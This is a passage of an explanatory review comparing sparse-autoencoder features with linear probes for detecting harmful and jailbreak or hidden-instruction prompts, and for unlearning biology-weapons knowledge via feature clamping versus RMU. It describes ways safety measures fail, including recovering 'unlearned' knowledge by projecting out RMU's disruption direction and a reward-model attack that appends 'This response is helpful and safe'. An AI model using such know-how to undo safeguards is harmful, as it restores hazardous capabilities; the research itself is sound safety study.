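Anthropic had reported more favourable results a few months earlier, in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful requests related to biological weapons, using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on other synthetic sets and on one they call "human". They present the work as preliminary, comparable to a few minutes' talk at a lab meeting.

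Bricken and colleagues' best feature classifiers used max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. On the synthetic sets, these classifiers did as well as classifiers on raw activations or slightly better. On the human set, classifiers that used only the last token did better in the smaller model, and raw activations slightly beat features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Max-pooling makes about 100 times as many active features available per prompt, and the researchers suspect that this led their classifiers to overfit the synthetic data, a problem that features were supposed to reduce.

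One of their results supports the original hypothesis. When they translated a synthetic set into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64, the feature classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The "living room" result was the opposite. One possible reason is that 90% of the data for this SAE was about biology, which may have given it better features for the subject. A classifier that uses many features also depends less on whether any one of them works in Korean.

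The SAE error mattered here too. Where features did worse than raw activations, adding a classifier trained on the error closed the gap. The error alone did about as well as the features. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty shrinks each activation slightly, which leaves some of the feature's direction in the error. The error in the first section's worked example arose this way.

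Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline was too weak. For raw activations, Anthropic's researchers had max-pooled each entry of the vector separately, but a single entry usually has no clear meaning, so its highest value says little. An attention-pooled probe avoids this by learning two vectors, q for which tokens to look at and v for what to look for:

score = Σₜ αₜ(xₜ·v), where αₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ·q)

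Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t, and the weights αₜ add up to 1. A token with a large xₜ·q therefore contributes most to the score.

The researchers compared the methods on a random sample of their datasets:

| Feature probe | Baseline | Datasets on which features win |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

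In the last row, each side uses the version chosen on validation data. Features lose more than half of their apparent wins once the baseline can also read the whole text. These percentages come from small counts. The paper reports a sample of 60 datasets, but the percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Kantamneni and colleagues did not have Anthropic's data, so they could not check whether a better baseline would also remove the advantage on translated prompts. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier.

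### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on probes for a single task of practical importance, detecting whether a user wants the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to do something harmful. The label depends on what the user wants, so a harmful request counts as harmful even if a jailbreak succeeds and the model complies.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, two public collections. The researchers added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. They also defused some requests by placing them inside an innocent task, such as counting the words in the text. A probe that only looks for alarming words would get these wrong. For the out-of-distribution set, they changed both the sources and the tricks:

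| | Training | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Source of harmless requests | Alpaca | Internal chat data, and requests that only look harmful |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role play and a string of odd characters | Two others |
| Innocent tasks | Count the words, ignore one instruction | Repeat in capitals, find synonyms |
| Number of examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

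The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and on 1,014 validation examples, and about 0.999 out of distribution. Probes with a single feature did worse and could not fit even the training data. Using about five features closed most of the gap, and using about 20 gave a nearly perfect fit. But these multi-feature probes transferred noticeably worse to the out-of-distribution data than the linear probe did, although the team had predicted they would transfer better.

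Sparsity was not the only handicap. The researchers also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original vector x. These probes can draw on all the features at once. The table shows how much performance they lost compared with a probe on x:

| SAE | Training | Validation or test | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Google's public SAEs) | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
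| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss in AUROC is negligible on familiar data but 0.04 to 0.05 out of distribution. There, about 4 or 5 in 100 pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt end up in the wrong order, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for the original vector. The SAE therefore seems to discard information that matters little on the training distribution but is needed elsewhere.

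The team first wondered whether its SAEs were unsuited to chats, because they had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on conversations with the model. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half the gap between feature probes and the linear probe. Training new SAEs on conversations from scratch did no better. Max-pooling helped only slightly. The researchers think the model already gathers the information about harm at the marker that ends the user's turn, so there is less to gain from reading the other tokens.

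The procedure favoured the linear probe in one respect, because the researchers had used SAE features to find and remove formatting differences between the two training sources. Without this clean-up, the linear probe might have learned those differences and transferred worse. The linear probe also performed so well that a feature probe could not have outperformed it.

### Why the feature probes transferred worse

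Smith and colleagues distinguish three things that a probe can learn: noise, which holds only for the particular training examples; spurious correlations, which hold throughout the training distribution but fail elsewhere; and the true signal, which holds inside and outside that distribution. All the probes with enough features did well on new examples from the training distribution, so they had not learned much noise. The difference between them must lie in how much they relied on spurious correlations instead of the true signal.

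The team had assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and that an SAE would have a feature or a small group of features for each. It gives four possible explanations for why this didn't work:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of basic concepts at all. Then even a perfect SAE wouldn't help a sparse probe.
- The basic concepts may exist, but the SAE may have learned distorted versions of them.
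- The SAE may lack some of the directions that make up the true signal, so that the probe has to approximate them with other features.
- The SAE may represent spurious correlations just as well as the true signal, which gives a sparse probe no reason to prefer the latter.

The team guesses that the cause is a mixture of these explanations. Training better SAEs could fix distorted or missing features. If harmful intent has no simple description in terms of the model's concepts, the problem is more fundamental, because harmful intent is the kind of thing developers want to detect. The people who labelled the data may also have used a vague notion of harm, but then it is surprising that a linear probe transfers so well.

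Kantamneni and colleagues' results on other tasks provide some evidence about these explanations. Removing irrelevant features helped only a little, which counts against spurious features as the main cause. The "living room" feature is clearly distorted. Probes did worse on reconstructed vectors even though they could combine all the features, which suggests that the reconstructions are missing information.

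### The team's decision

After these experiments, the team decided to deprioritise "fundamental SAE research for the moment" and explore other directions. It called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Other studies had also found negative results on probing, unlearning and steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). The few successes with clear baselines were mostly in niche or contrived settings, and SAEs had known defects such as absorption. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform baselines.

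In their announcement, Smith and colleagues write that SAEs are not useless and that they will keep using them, especially to explore puzzling behaviour and check datasets. They doubt that SAEs or related methods such as transcoders will transform interpretability any time soon, and they "speculate" that the field has invested too much in them. They would consider returning to SAE research if someone made significant progress on the core problems, and they recommend that further work focus on understanding those problems instead of improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

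### A test of SAEs or of sparse classifiers?

Nanda had argued that a complete and crisp decomposition into interpretable concepts should have done better. Samuel Marks, first author on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, replied that even a perfect SAE, with understandable features and nothing missing, might not produce sparse probes that transfer much better than ordinary ones. Marks thinks the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which might have been true but is not a claim about SAEs, or even about neural networks. He therefore sees the result as a limitation of interpretability in general, on a task where there was never much reason to expect it to help.

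Nanda answered that the decision rested on much more than this experiment, and that the team disagreed about how much weight to give it. But he said the team cares about detecting harmful intent, and he counts it against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't. He would have been content with features that did slightly worse. He argued that a large gap means the SAE failed to find the right concepts, either because the SAE is bad or because harmful intent is not one of the model's concepts. Arthur Conmy, also on the team, agreed with most of what Marks had said. He added that he had become more sceptical of interpretability in general, but still thought SAEs had achieved too little for the effort spent on them.

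Marks then narrowed his objection to experiments that use the SAE only to limit a probe to a few features. He considers an experiment a fair test if a person uses the features' meanings to decide which ones the probe may use, as in SHIFT.

The objection is convincing for the sparse probes. Smith and colleagues come close to making it when they write that they are no longer sure whether even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes out of distribution. But it doesn't explain the results on reconstructed vectors. Those probes were not sparse and still lost 0.04 to 0.05 out of distribution, so this loss comes from the SAE.

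A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post suggested that the model may represent a concept close to harmful intent but not identical to it, and that the SAE feature may capture that concept instead. A probe on this feature would then predict human labels less accurately but better show which concept the model uses. The commenter proposed using probes to predict the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request it has only partly read. A feature for the model's own concept should be an advantage on that task.

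### Is the dictionary at fault?

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that a good dictionary would beat linear probes and that SAEs fail because theirs are bad. Their starting point is that under superposition, a rule that is linear in the concepts may no longer be linear in the activations. They compare how many dimensions it takes to recover the concepts. If there are d concepts, of which at most k are active at once, the requirements grow roughly as follows:

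nonlinear recovery: k × log(d/k)

linear recovery: (k² / log k) × log(d/k)

Ignoring constant factors, representing a million concepts with 100 active at once would take about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical model has around 4,000, which would be enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery.

To test this, Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated synthetic activations with known concepts and left certain combinations out of the training data. For example, concept 1 might appear only with concept 2 in training and only with concept 3 in the test. A probe for concept 1 could then do well in training by detecting concept 2, but this would not work in the test. They then used sparse coding, which searches for the best sparse combination of directions for each vector instead of using an encoder. Given the true directions, it reached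 about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When it had to learn the directions, it reached 92% for up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for the linear probe, but it did worse than the probe when there were many more concepts.

SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size. Keeping an SAE's directions and replacing only its encoder with the search hardly improved the results, which showed that the directions themselves were wrong. This supports the explanation that SAEs distort or miss concepts, at least for data that fits the assumptions of superposition.

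On real activations, the differences are much smaller. These are average accuracies over eight text classification datasets:

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE features | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Sparse coding with a learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

In Gemma-2-2B, SAE features did worse than raw activations on seven datasets and about as well on the eighth. Sparse coding beat raw activations by less than 0.2 points in both models. The test data came from the same distribution as the training data, so these figures don't show whether a better dictionary would help with new combinations of real concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that tests this.

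### Harder shifts and some successes

The linear probe may have scored near-perfectly on harmful requests partly because the new data was fairly similar to its training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails or other data that an AI agent reads. He trained classifiers on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. Classifiers trained on raw activations of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 on left-out datasets. They recognised 91% of the prompts in AdvBench, the collection that Smith and colleagues used for their new harmful requests, but only 43% of those in HarmBench.

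Features did worse overall in this model, with an AUROC of 0.838. The features came from layer 27 and the raw activations from layer 31, but raw activations from layer 27 were about as accurate, so the choice of layer probably doesn't explain the gap. The results also varied a lot between datasets. Feature classifiers were more accurate than raw ones on 9 of 17 held-out datasets (Fomin merged two of the 18), but much less accurate on some large ones. In one collection of hidden instructions, they classified 26% of the prompts correctly, compared with 63% for raw activations.

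In Gemma-3-27B the order was reversed, with probes on features reaching 76.2% accuracy on held-out datasets and probes on raw activations 68.3%. This is a sizeable advantage on a task that matters for safety, and it shows that raw activations don't always do better under distribution shift. However, the result comes from only one model and one SAE.

Fomin also measured how much each feature's usefulness depends on a single dataset. If a feature's weight in the classifier is 0.8 with all datasets and falls to 0.2 when one is missing, its retention is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Features with a retention below 0.5 count as shortcuts. Of the 50 most important features, 28% were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B and 44% in Gemma-3-27B. But removing the 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points on a scale of 100, because other features compensated. So a feature classifier can contain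 many spurious signals, and deleting the ones a researcher has identified may not help.

Other positive results depend on the choice of baseline. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers on SAE features beat classifiers on raw activations in safety-related tasks, but they pooled features over the whole text, while the baseline used only the last token. However, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues point out in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), that Kantamneni and colleagues also pooled features over the whole text, so pooling alone can't explain why the two studies disagree. Finding the cause would require a comparison with the same model, data, feature selection and classifier.

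*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports success on a different task, detecting when someone has altered a pair of answers so that a reward model prefers the wrong one. The alterations include paraphrasing the answers or adding "This response is helpful and safe" to the worse one. A small neural network detected them much better with SAE features than with raw activations, where the difference between altered and normal pairs was almost invisible. But the network's input was the absolute difference between the two answers in each entry of the vector. For raw activations, this discards information that may be important, since differences of (1, −1) and (1, 1) point in quite different directions but both become (1, 1). Feature differences lose their signs too, but each feature is more likely to mean something by itself. The comparison may therefore have the same weakness as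 max-pooling raw activations.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that, for most of the vision models it tested, classifiers on SAE features were more accurate out of distribution than classifiers on the original activations. This was not true for ResNet, an older type of network. The researchers had trained the SAEs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before fitting the classifiers, and they suspect this made the classes easier to learn.

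## Removing biology knowledge by clamping features

Unlearning uses a model's features to change what the model can do, whereas a probe only reads them. SAEs look well suited to unlearning. If a model has some features for virology and others for US history, a researcher could suppress the virology features, leave the history features alone, and read the features' labels to see what she had removed.

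In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove biology knowledge from two small Google chat models, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it, by clamping features. Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model's weights, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether the knowledge is gone or just no longer appears in the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues hoped that an interpretable method would give more confidence about this. Clamping features could therefore fall short by doing more damage than fine-tuning for the same amount of unlearning, or by leaving the same doubt about whether the knowledge is gone.

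### Questions the model can answer in any order

The test questions come from WMDP-bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). It has 1,273 questions with four options each, which specialists wrote about topics close to the knowledge needed for biological weapons. The specialists removed questions they considered too sensitive to publish. One model was about as accurate on 122 of the removed questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the removed ones.

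The smaller Gemma model, gemma-2b-it, answers 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly (44.0%), and guessing would give about 25%. Many of its right answers could therefore be luck. Four options can appear in 24 different orders, and Farrell and colleagues kept a question only if the model answered it correctly in all 24. This left 172 questions. (For gemma-2-2b-it, the paper prints the impossible count of 1,522 out of 1,273.)

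A model that picked a letter at random each time would pass this filter about once in 280 trillion questions, but a model that always prefers the same option, whatever its position, passes whenever that option is right. In WMDP-bio, the longest option is right in 42% of the questions, and options such as "All of the above" are usually right, so a model can beat chance by preferring such options. When the researchers showed gemma-2b-it only the options, it still answered 39 of the 172 filtered questions correctly in all 24 orders. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that three other models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing them. For nearly a quarter of the filtered questions, a wrong answer after the intervention therefore need not mean that the model has lost any biology knowledge.

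Farrell and colleagues measured side effects in two ways. The first uses questions about US history, geography, computer science and human ageing from MMLU, a general test of knowledge. Applying the same filter to these left 97 questions for gemma-2b-it and 300 for gemma-2-2b-it. They also test whether the model can still handle multiple-choice questions at all. The second measure is added loss, which is how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token in 50,000 tokens of ordinary web text.

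Neither measure focuses on harmless biology, where side effects are most likely. In the abstract on the workshop's website, Farrell and colleagues describe unlearning biology-related knowledge "with minimal side-effects". Their measurements can support only the narrower claim in the published paper's abstract, which is limited to some of the WMDP-bio questions and to side effects "in domains other than biology".

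### Choosing features and clamping them

Selecting features requires no labels. The researchers ran the model on a forget set of biology papers related to the WMDP-bio questions and a retain set of Wikipedia articles, and measured the share of tokens in each set on which each feature is active. They discarded features active on more than a small share of the retain set, for example 1%, and ranked the rest by how often they are active on the forget set. With a 1% threshold, a feature active on 0.2% of the Wikipedia tokens and 6% of the biology tokens would rank above one active on 0.1% and 4%. A feature active on 2% and 10% would be discarded, although it is active on more of the biology text than either.

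This procedure finds features that are typical of the biology papers, whether or not they represent dangerous knowledge. It would select a feature for virology in general, and might select one for the style of scientific papers.

The intervention is conditional. At each token, the researchers set a selected feature to a fixed negative value −s if it is active, and leave it at zero if it isn't. With the SAE error left in place, the vector at a token where feature i is active becomes:

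x′ = x − (fᵢ + s)vᵢ

If the feature's activation is 3 and s is 20, the vector moves by 23 units against the feature's direction. The vector stays the same at tokens where the feature is inactive, which keeps side effects small because a biology feature is inactive on most web text. Farrell and colleagues also tried multiplying activations by a negative number, which removed about as much knowledge but did more damage, especially with several features at once. Karvonen and colleagues later based the unlearning score in SAEBench on the fixed-value procedure.

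### Feature 9163 and a question about bats

The paper's main example is feature 9163, from an SAE with about 16,000 features that the researchers trained on layer 9 of gemma-2b-it. It activates on text about evolution, natural selection, mutation and adaptation. It responds to similar topics in web text, but its highest activation in a sample of that text was 2.6, compared with 10.88 in an equally large sample of WMDP-bio text.

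They tested it on a question about why bats in captivity carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. The right answer, A, is that human activity exerts selective pressure. The feature is active mainly on the words of this answer. Without any intervention, the model chooses A with a probability above 99%. The researchers then set the feature to lower and lower values:

| Value of feature 9163 | Model's answer | Added loss on web text |
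|---|---|---|
| 0 (ablation) | A, above 99% | Not noticeable |
| Down to −5 | A, almost unchanged | Very small |
| −10 to −15 | Moving from A to C | Very small |
| −18 to −20 | C, above 99% | Very small |
| Below −20, as far as −200 | About the same as at −20 | Rises by orders of magnitude, but stays low |

Accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions did not fall at any clamp value down to −30. The researchers also clamped randomly chosen features that are active on this question. Some had no effect, and others changed the answer but did a lot of damage elsewhere. Only biology features changed the answer with little damage.

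When the researchers rearranged the answer options, the clamp produced a wrong answer in 19 of the 24 possible orders. Random guessing would be right in about 6 orders, so the 5 right answers are consistent with successful unlearning. For other features and questions, the number of wrong answers ranged from 2 to 24.

However, the model doesn't seem to be guessing, since in the original order it switches from near certainty about A to near certainty about C. Farrell and colleagues point out that an intervention may destroy knowledge, which should lead to guesses, or replace it, which can lead to consistent wrong answers. They leave open which is easier or more desirable. A less interesting explanation is that the clamp may make the right answer look wrong without affecting the model's knowledge of bats or resistance. The feature is active mainly on the words of the right answer, so clamping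 it mostly alters how the model represents that option. Questions on which the same feature is active mainly on a wrong option would help test this explanation, since the clamp should then leave the right answer alone.

The example also shows why the lack of a test on harmless biology matters. Natural selection is ordinary school biology, and clamping this feature could easily damage answers about finches or peppered moths as well.

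### RMU, the fine-tuning rival

The baseline is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published together with the benchmark. RMU changes the weights by training the model on two kinds of text at once. Let h_new be the activation vector at a chosen layer of the model under training, and h_old the vector of the original model at the same token. The two loss terms are:

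L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖h_new − r·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

Here u is a random unit vector, fixed throughout training, and r sets the target vector's length. The first term pulls activations on dangerous text towards this long, meaningless vector, which the later layers cannot process properly. The second term keeps activations on other text close to their original values. Training minimises L_forget + β·L_retain, where β sets the balance between the two terms, and updates the weights of only three layers.

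Li and colleagues developed RMU by simplifying an earlier method that steered activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. They found that the effect came from making the activations longer, and that a random direction worked as well.

These are the accuracies, in percent, for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, with 25% expected from guessing:

| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
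|---|---|---|
| WMDP-bio | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |

RMU brings accuracy on WMDP-bio close to chance and barely affects the MMLU average over all subjects. But it also wipes out the model's score on MMLU's virology questions, which Li and colleagues count as introductory knowledge that a good method would keep. RMU is a strong baseline on the measures Farrell and colleagues used, but they didn't report the virology score, which shows that it removes knowledge much less precisely.

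### Ten, twenty and fifty features

Farrell and colleagues ran their main comparison on gemma-2-2b-it, using one of Google's public SAEs with about 16,000 features at layer 3. They clamped the top 10, 20 or 50 features at several strengths and ran RMU with a range of settings. The score is the share of the filtered WMDP-bio questions that the changed model still answers correctly, and the original model scores 100%.

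Clamping features and RMU reached similar levels of unlearning. At these levels, clamping hurt performance on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, and clamping fewer features did not clearly help. On web text, clamping appeared to add less loss than RMU. Clamping 10 features added less loss than clamping 20 or 50.

The two side-effect measures probably disagree because added loss is an average over many tokens, while the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token. The selected features are inactive on most of the tokens in that average, but clamping a feature anywhere in a question can change the answer. Some features may also respond to the multiple-choice format itself. For someone who wants the model to keep answering questions about history, the MMLU result matters more, so RMU is the better method.

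On gemma-2b-it, the researchers also tried selecting features by their estimated effect on answers to the WMDP-bio questions, then discarding those that caused too many wrong answers on MMLU questions. This worked slightly better than selecting by frequency, but it chose features using the same kind of questions later used to measure success, so they also ran a version with separate questions for selection and testing. RMU did very well on this model too, with little added loss and no damage to performance on the unrelated questions. But after RMU, the model answered "A" to 62% of questions, up from 25%, which looks more like general disruption than a loss of knowledge.

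Farrell and colleagues conclude that SAE training or the way researchers intervene on features would have to change considerably for this kind of unlearning to work. Their comparison supports this conclusion for these two models and for SAEs of this size.

### Does the feature only detect the topic?

A few months earlier, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) studied how RMU works inside Zephyr-7B. On dangerous prompts, the fine-tuned model's activation vectors grow sharply in length at the layer RMU targets, and the model produces gibberish. In effect, the model detects a dangerous topic and adds a large amount of noise to its own residual stream.

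Arditi and Chughtai then tried to remove the junk. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on dangerous prompts, took the difference between the average activations, and projected this direction out of the fine-tuned model's activations. The model became coherent again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP-bio. Based on the figures in the table above, that would raise its accuracy from 31% to roughly 54%. On the cybersecurity questions, which RMU had also targeted, it regained about 45% of the lost accuracy. Much of the knowledge was therefore still in the model. They suspect that the rest did not come back because RMU had repurposed neurons that the model needs for these topics, but their preliminary tests were inconclusive.

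Clamping features could work the same way. The encoder would detect the topic, and the clamp would add a large vector that disrupts whatever the model does next. If so, any large vector would work, regardless of its direction. To test this, Farrell and colleagues intervened when the original features activated, but clamped a randomly chosen feature in place of each one, so that the added vector pointed in an unrelated direction.

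Random directions gave different results in the two models. In gemma-2-2b-it, with the top 10 features at layer 3, they removed much less knowledge and added more loss than the features' own directions, so the features' directions contribute something there that random ones don't. In gemma-2b-it, at layer 9, random directions worked as well as the features' own. The two experiments differ in the model, the layer, the SAE and the method of selecting features, so it is unclear which difference is responsible.

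The result for gemma-2b-it weakens the paper's main example, feature 9163, which comes from the same model and layer. The control used a set of features, not this one alone, but it gives a good reason to doubt that the direction's meaning explains why the answer changed. The positive result for gemma-2-2b-it shows that some directions disrupt biology answers more efficiently than others, possibly because later layers rely on them when processing biology. It does not show that the knowledge is stored along those directions.

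If a feature is useful mainly because it detects the topic, a linear probe could do the same job, and the experiments on harmful requests suggest that it might do it better. A natural baseline would be to shift the model's activations in a fixed direction whenever a probe detects the topic. Farrell and colleagues don't include this baseline, though they propose comparing their method with directions computed from pairs of biology and non-biology prompts.

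### Why ablation should have been enough

The strongest reason to doubt that feature 9163 carries the relevant knowledge is that ablating it has no effect. If the model used what this feature represents to answer the question, setting the feature to zero should at least lower its confidence. To get an effect, the researchers had to push the feature to about −18, which is larger in magnitude than any activation they observed and which the model's SAE could never produce. The resulting answer shows how the model reacts to a strong signal that never occurs in normal use, not how it behaves after losing a piece of information.

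Because of absorption and reconstruction error, ablation may leave part of the concept in place, and clamping the feature to a negative value could cancel this remainder. If negative clamping did only this, projecting the feature's direction out of the vector should work as well, but Farrell and colleagues do not report this test. It also seems unlikely that the remainder is nearly twice as large as the feature's highest observed activation. Alternatively, the model might store the answer in several redundant ways, so that no single feature is necessary. That would explain why ablation fails, but it would also mean that clamping one feature doesn't remove the knowledge.

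*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a model can know something it doesn't produce. Suppressing a single feature for French in Gemma 3 stopped the model from writing French, but it could still understand the language. The model would have passed an unlearning test that measured only its French output. WMDP-bio has the same weakness, because it records only which option the model chooses.

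### The knowledge stays in the weights

Clamping leaves the model's weights unchanged, as Farrell and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the SAE and recover all of the original knowledge. The method could still be useful when a company runs the model on its own servers and users can only send it prompts. But there, clamping filters what the model can express, so one should compare it with other filters, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests.

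RMU does change the weights, but its unlearning isn't permanent either. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity texts used for forgetting, it recovered its score on the cybersecurity questions, and they write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They had also trained linear probes on the activations of unlearned models and found accuracy only slightly above chance, which they took as evidence that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. Arditi and Chughtai's result shows that this evidence was too weak, because a probe can fail on disrupted activations even if much of the knowledge is still in the model.

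Recovery tests can also overstate how much knowledge a model kept after unlearning. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some of these tests add substantial new information to the model, so it may be learning the material again. This is a fair objection to fine-tuning the model on the texts it was supposed to forget. It applies much less to removing a single direction, which can hardly teach the model hundreds of facts about biology. It doesn't apply to clamped features, because switching off the clamp restores the original model exactly.

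Farrell and colleagues suggested that wider SAEs with more specific features might do better. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, 2026) tested wider SAEs on forgetting information about invented authors, and found that they did better in larger models but not in GPT-2 Small. Other work, such as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), keeps the same dictionary and changes how features are clamped. Both changes could make the suppression more precise, but neither removes anything from the model's weights.

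## Later methods for unlearning with features

Farrell and colleagues clamped features from ordinary SAEs one token at a time, without changing the model's weights, and their method did worse than RMU. Later researchers changed each of these choices, and several of their methods match or beat RMU, so the original negative result doesn't hold for feature-based unlearning in general. But for methods that only clamp features, most of the improvement seems to come from better decisions about when to intervene, and it isn't clear that this requires an SAE.

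### Using features as a trigger

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* addresses the problem that features are often very slightly active, so a rule that clamps them whenever they are above zero intervenes too often. The researchers worked with Gemma-2-2B and picked features that are frequent in dangerous biology texts and rare in harmless ones. Their first method, Clamp Prime, only raises the threshold a little. Their second, the refusal clamp, doesn't change the biology features. When one of them exceeds the threshold, it sets a different feature, which an automatic label links to refusing requests, to a large negative value.

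| Model | WMDP-bio | Four MMLU subjects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.81 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.80 |
| Refusal clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.82 |

The combined score multiplies the share of above-chance MMLU accuracy that the model keeps by the share of above-chance WMDP-bio accuracy that it loses. RMU keeps all of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU and loses 81% of it on WMDP-bio. The refusal clamp has a very slightly higher combined score but loses 3.6 points on MMLU, so it ties with RMU at best. The researchers also gave RMU harmless texts from Wikipedia instead of biology texts. That probably matters little, since only one of the four MMLU subjects, human ageing, has much to do with biology.

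The refusal clamp worked even though its direction has nothing to do with biology. If the refusal label is right, a negative value should make the model refuse less. In a small adversarial test, the model produced gibberish. The biology features therefore seem to detect the topic, while the clamp disrupts the model. This fits the earlier finding that random directions worked as well as the features' own directions in gemma-2b-it.

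### Judging the whole text

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, base the decision on the whole text instead of single tokens. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, ranks features by their average squared activation on the texts to forget, divided by the same average on ordinary text. From the top few percent it takes the 20 or 30 features that are most active on the texts to forget. For a new text x, it then computes:

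ρ(x) = share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active

The threshold is the value of ρ that 95% of a set of Wikipedia texts fall below. If a text exceeds it, the method sets every selected feature to −500 at every token, including tokens where the feature was inactive. Otherwise it does nothing. Suppose the threshold is 10% and a prompt has 40 tokens. If selected features are active on three tokens, ρ is 7.5% and the model runs normally, whereas Farrell and colleagues' method would clamp features at those three tokens. If selected features are active on ten tokens, ρ is 25% and the method clamps them at all 40.

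The main test used gemma-2-2b-it, an SAE at layer 3, and only questions that the model had answered correctly in all 24 orders. There were 522 such questions for biology, which is probably the number that Farrell and colleagues misprinted as 1,522. For each method, the table shows the setting that removed most while keeping at least 99% of the score on unrelated MMLU questions:

| Method | WMDP-bio | WMDP-cyber |
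|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues' clamping | 59.2% | 52.7% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 88.0% |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 26.7% |

This clearly reverses the earlier result on the same model and layer, and poorly tuned baselines don't explain it. The search covered 280 combinations of settings for RMU and 150 for the older clamping method, but only 48 for the guardrails, although RMU's learning rate was fixed. The guardrails also did best among settings that kept only 95% of the MMLU score.

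Muhamed and colleagues also tested which of their changes mattered. WMDP-bio accuracy was about 8 points lower on average with their way of selecting features than with the older way. Strong clamps on the same features removed the biology answers but damaged the MMLU results when used without the whole-text decision. Adding that decision kept MMLU above 99% even with strong clamps.

As with the older clamping method, a plain classifier might serve as that gate just as well, but the baselines don't include one. The paper proves that a threshold on ρ is the best possible classifier for a given rate of false alarms. But the proof assumes that the odds of a text belonging to the forget set depend only on ρ and never fall as ρ rises. A comparison with a probe would test whether anything else about the text could help, which the proof assumes is impossible.

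The WMDP tests also leave out the harmless questions most likely to cause false alarms. A gate calibrated on Wikipedia could well treat a harmless question about cells as dangerous, but the MMLU questions for the biology experiment include computer science and no biology. For the cybersecurity experiment, the researchers replaced computer science with biology.

In a more demanding benchmark, the researchers fine-tuned a model on BBC news articles and then tried to make it forget some and remember others. With the guardrails, the score for knowledge of the articles to forget fell from 29.5 to 0.4, while the score for the others only fell from 26.8 to 25.7. A detector of broad topics could hardly separate the two sets this well, so the selected features must carry more specific information. RMU only lowered the score for the articles to forget to 26.6, which suggests its settings didn't suit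 the task.

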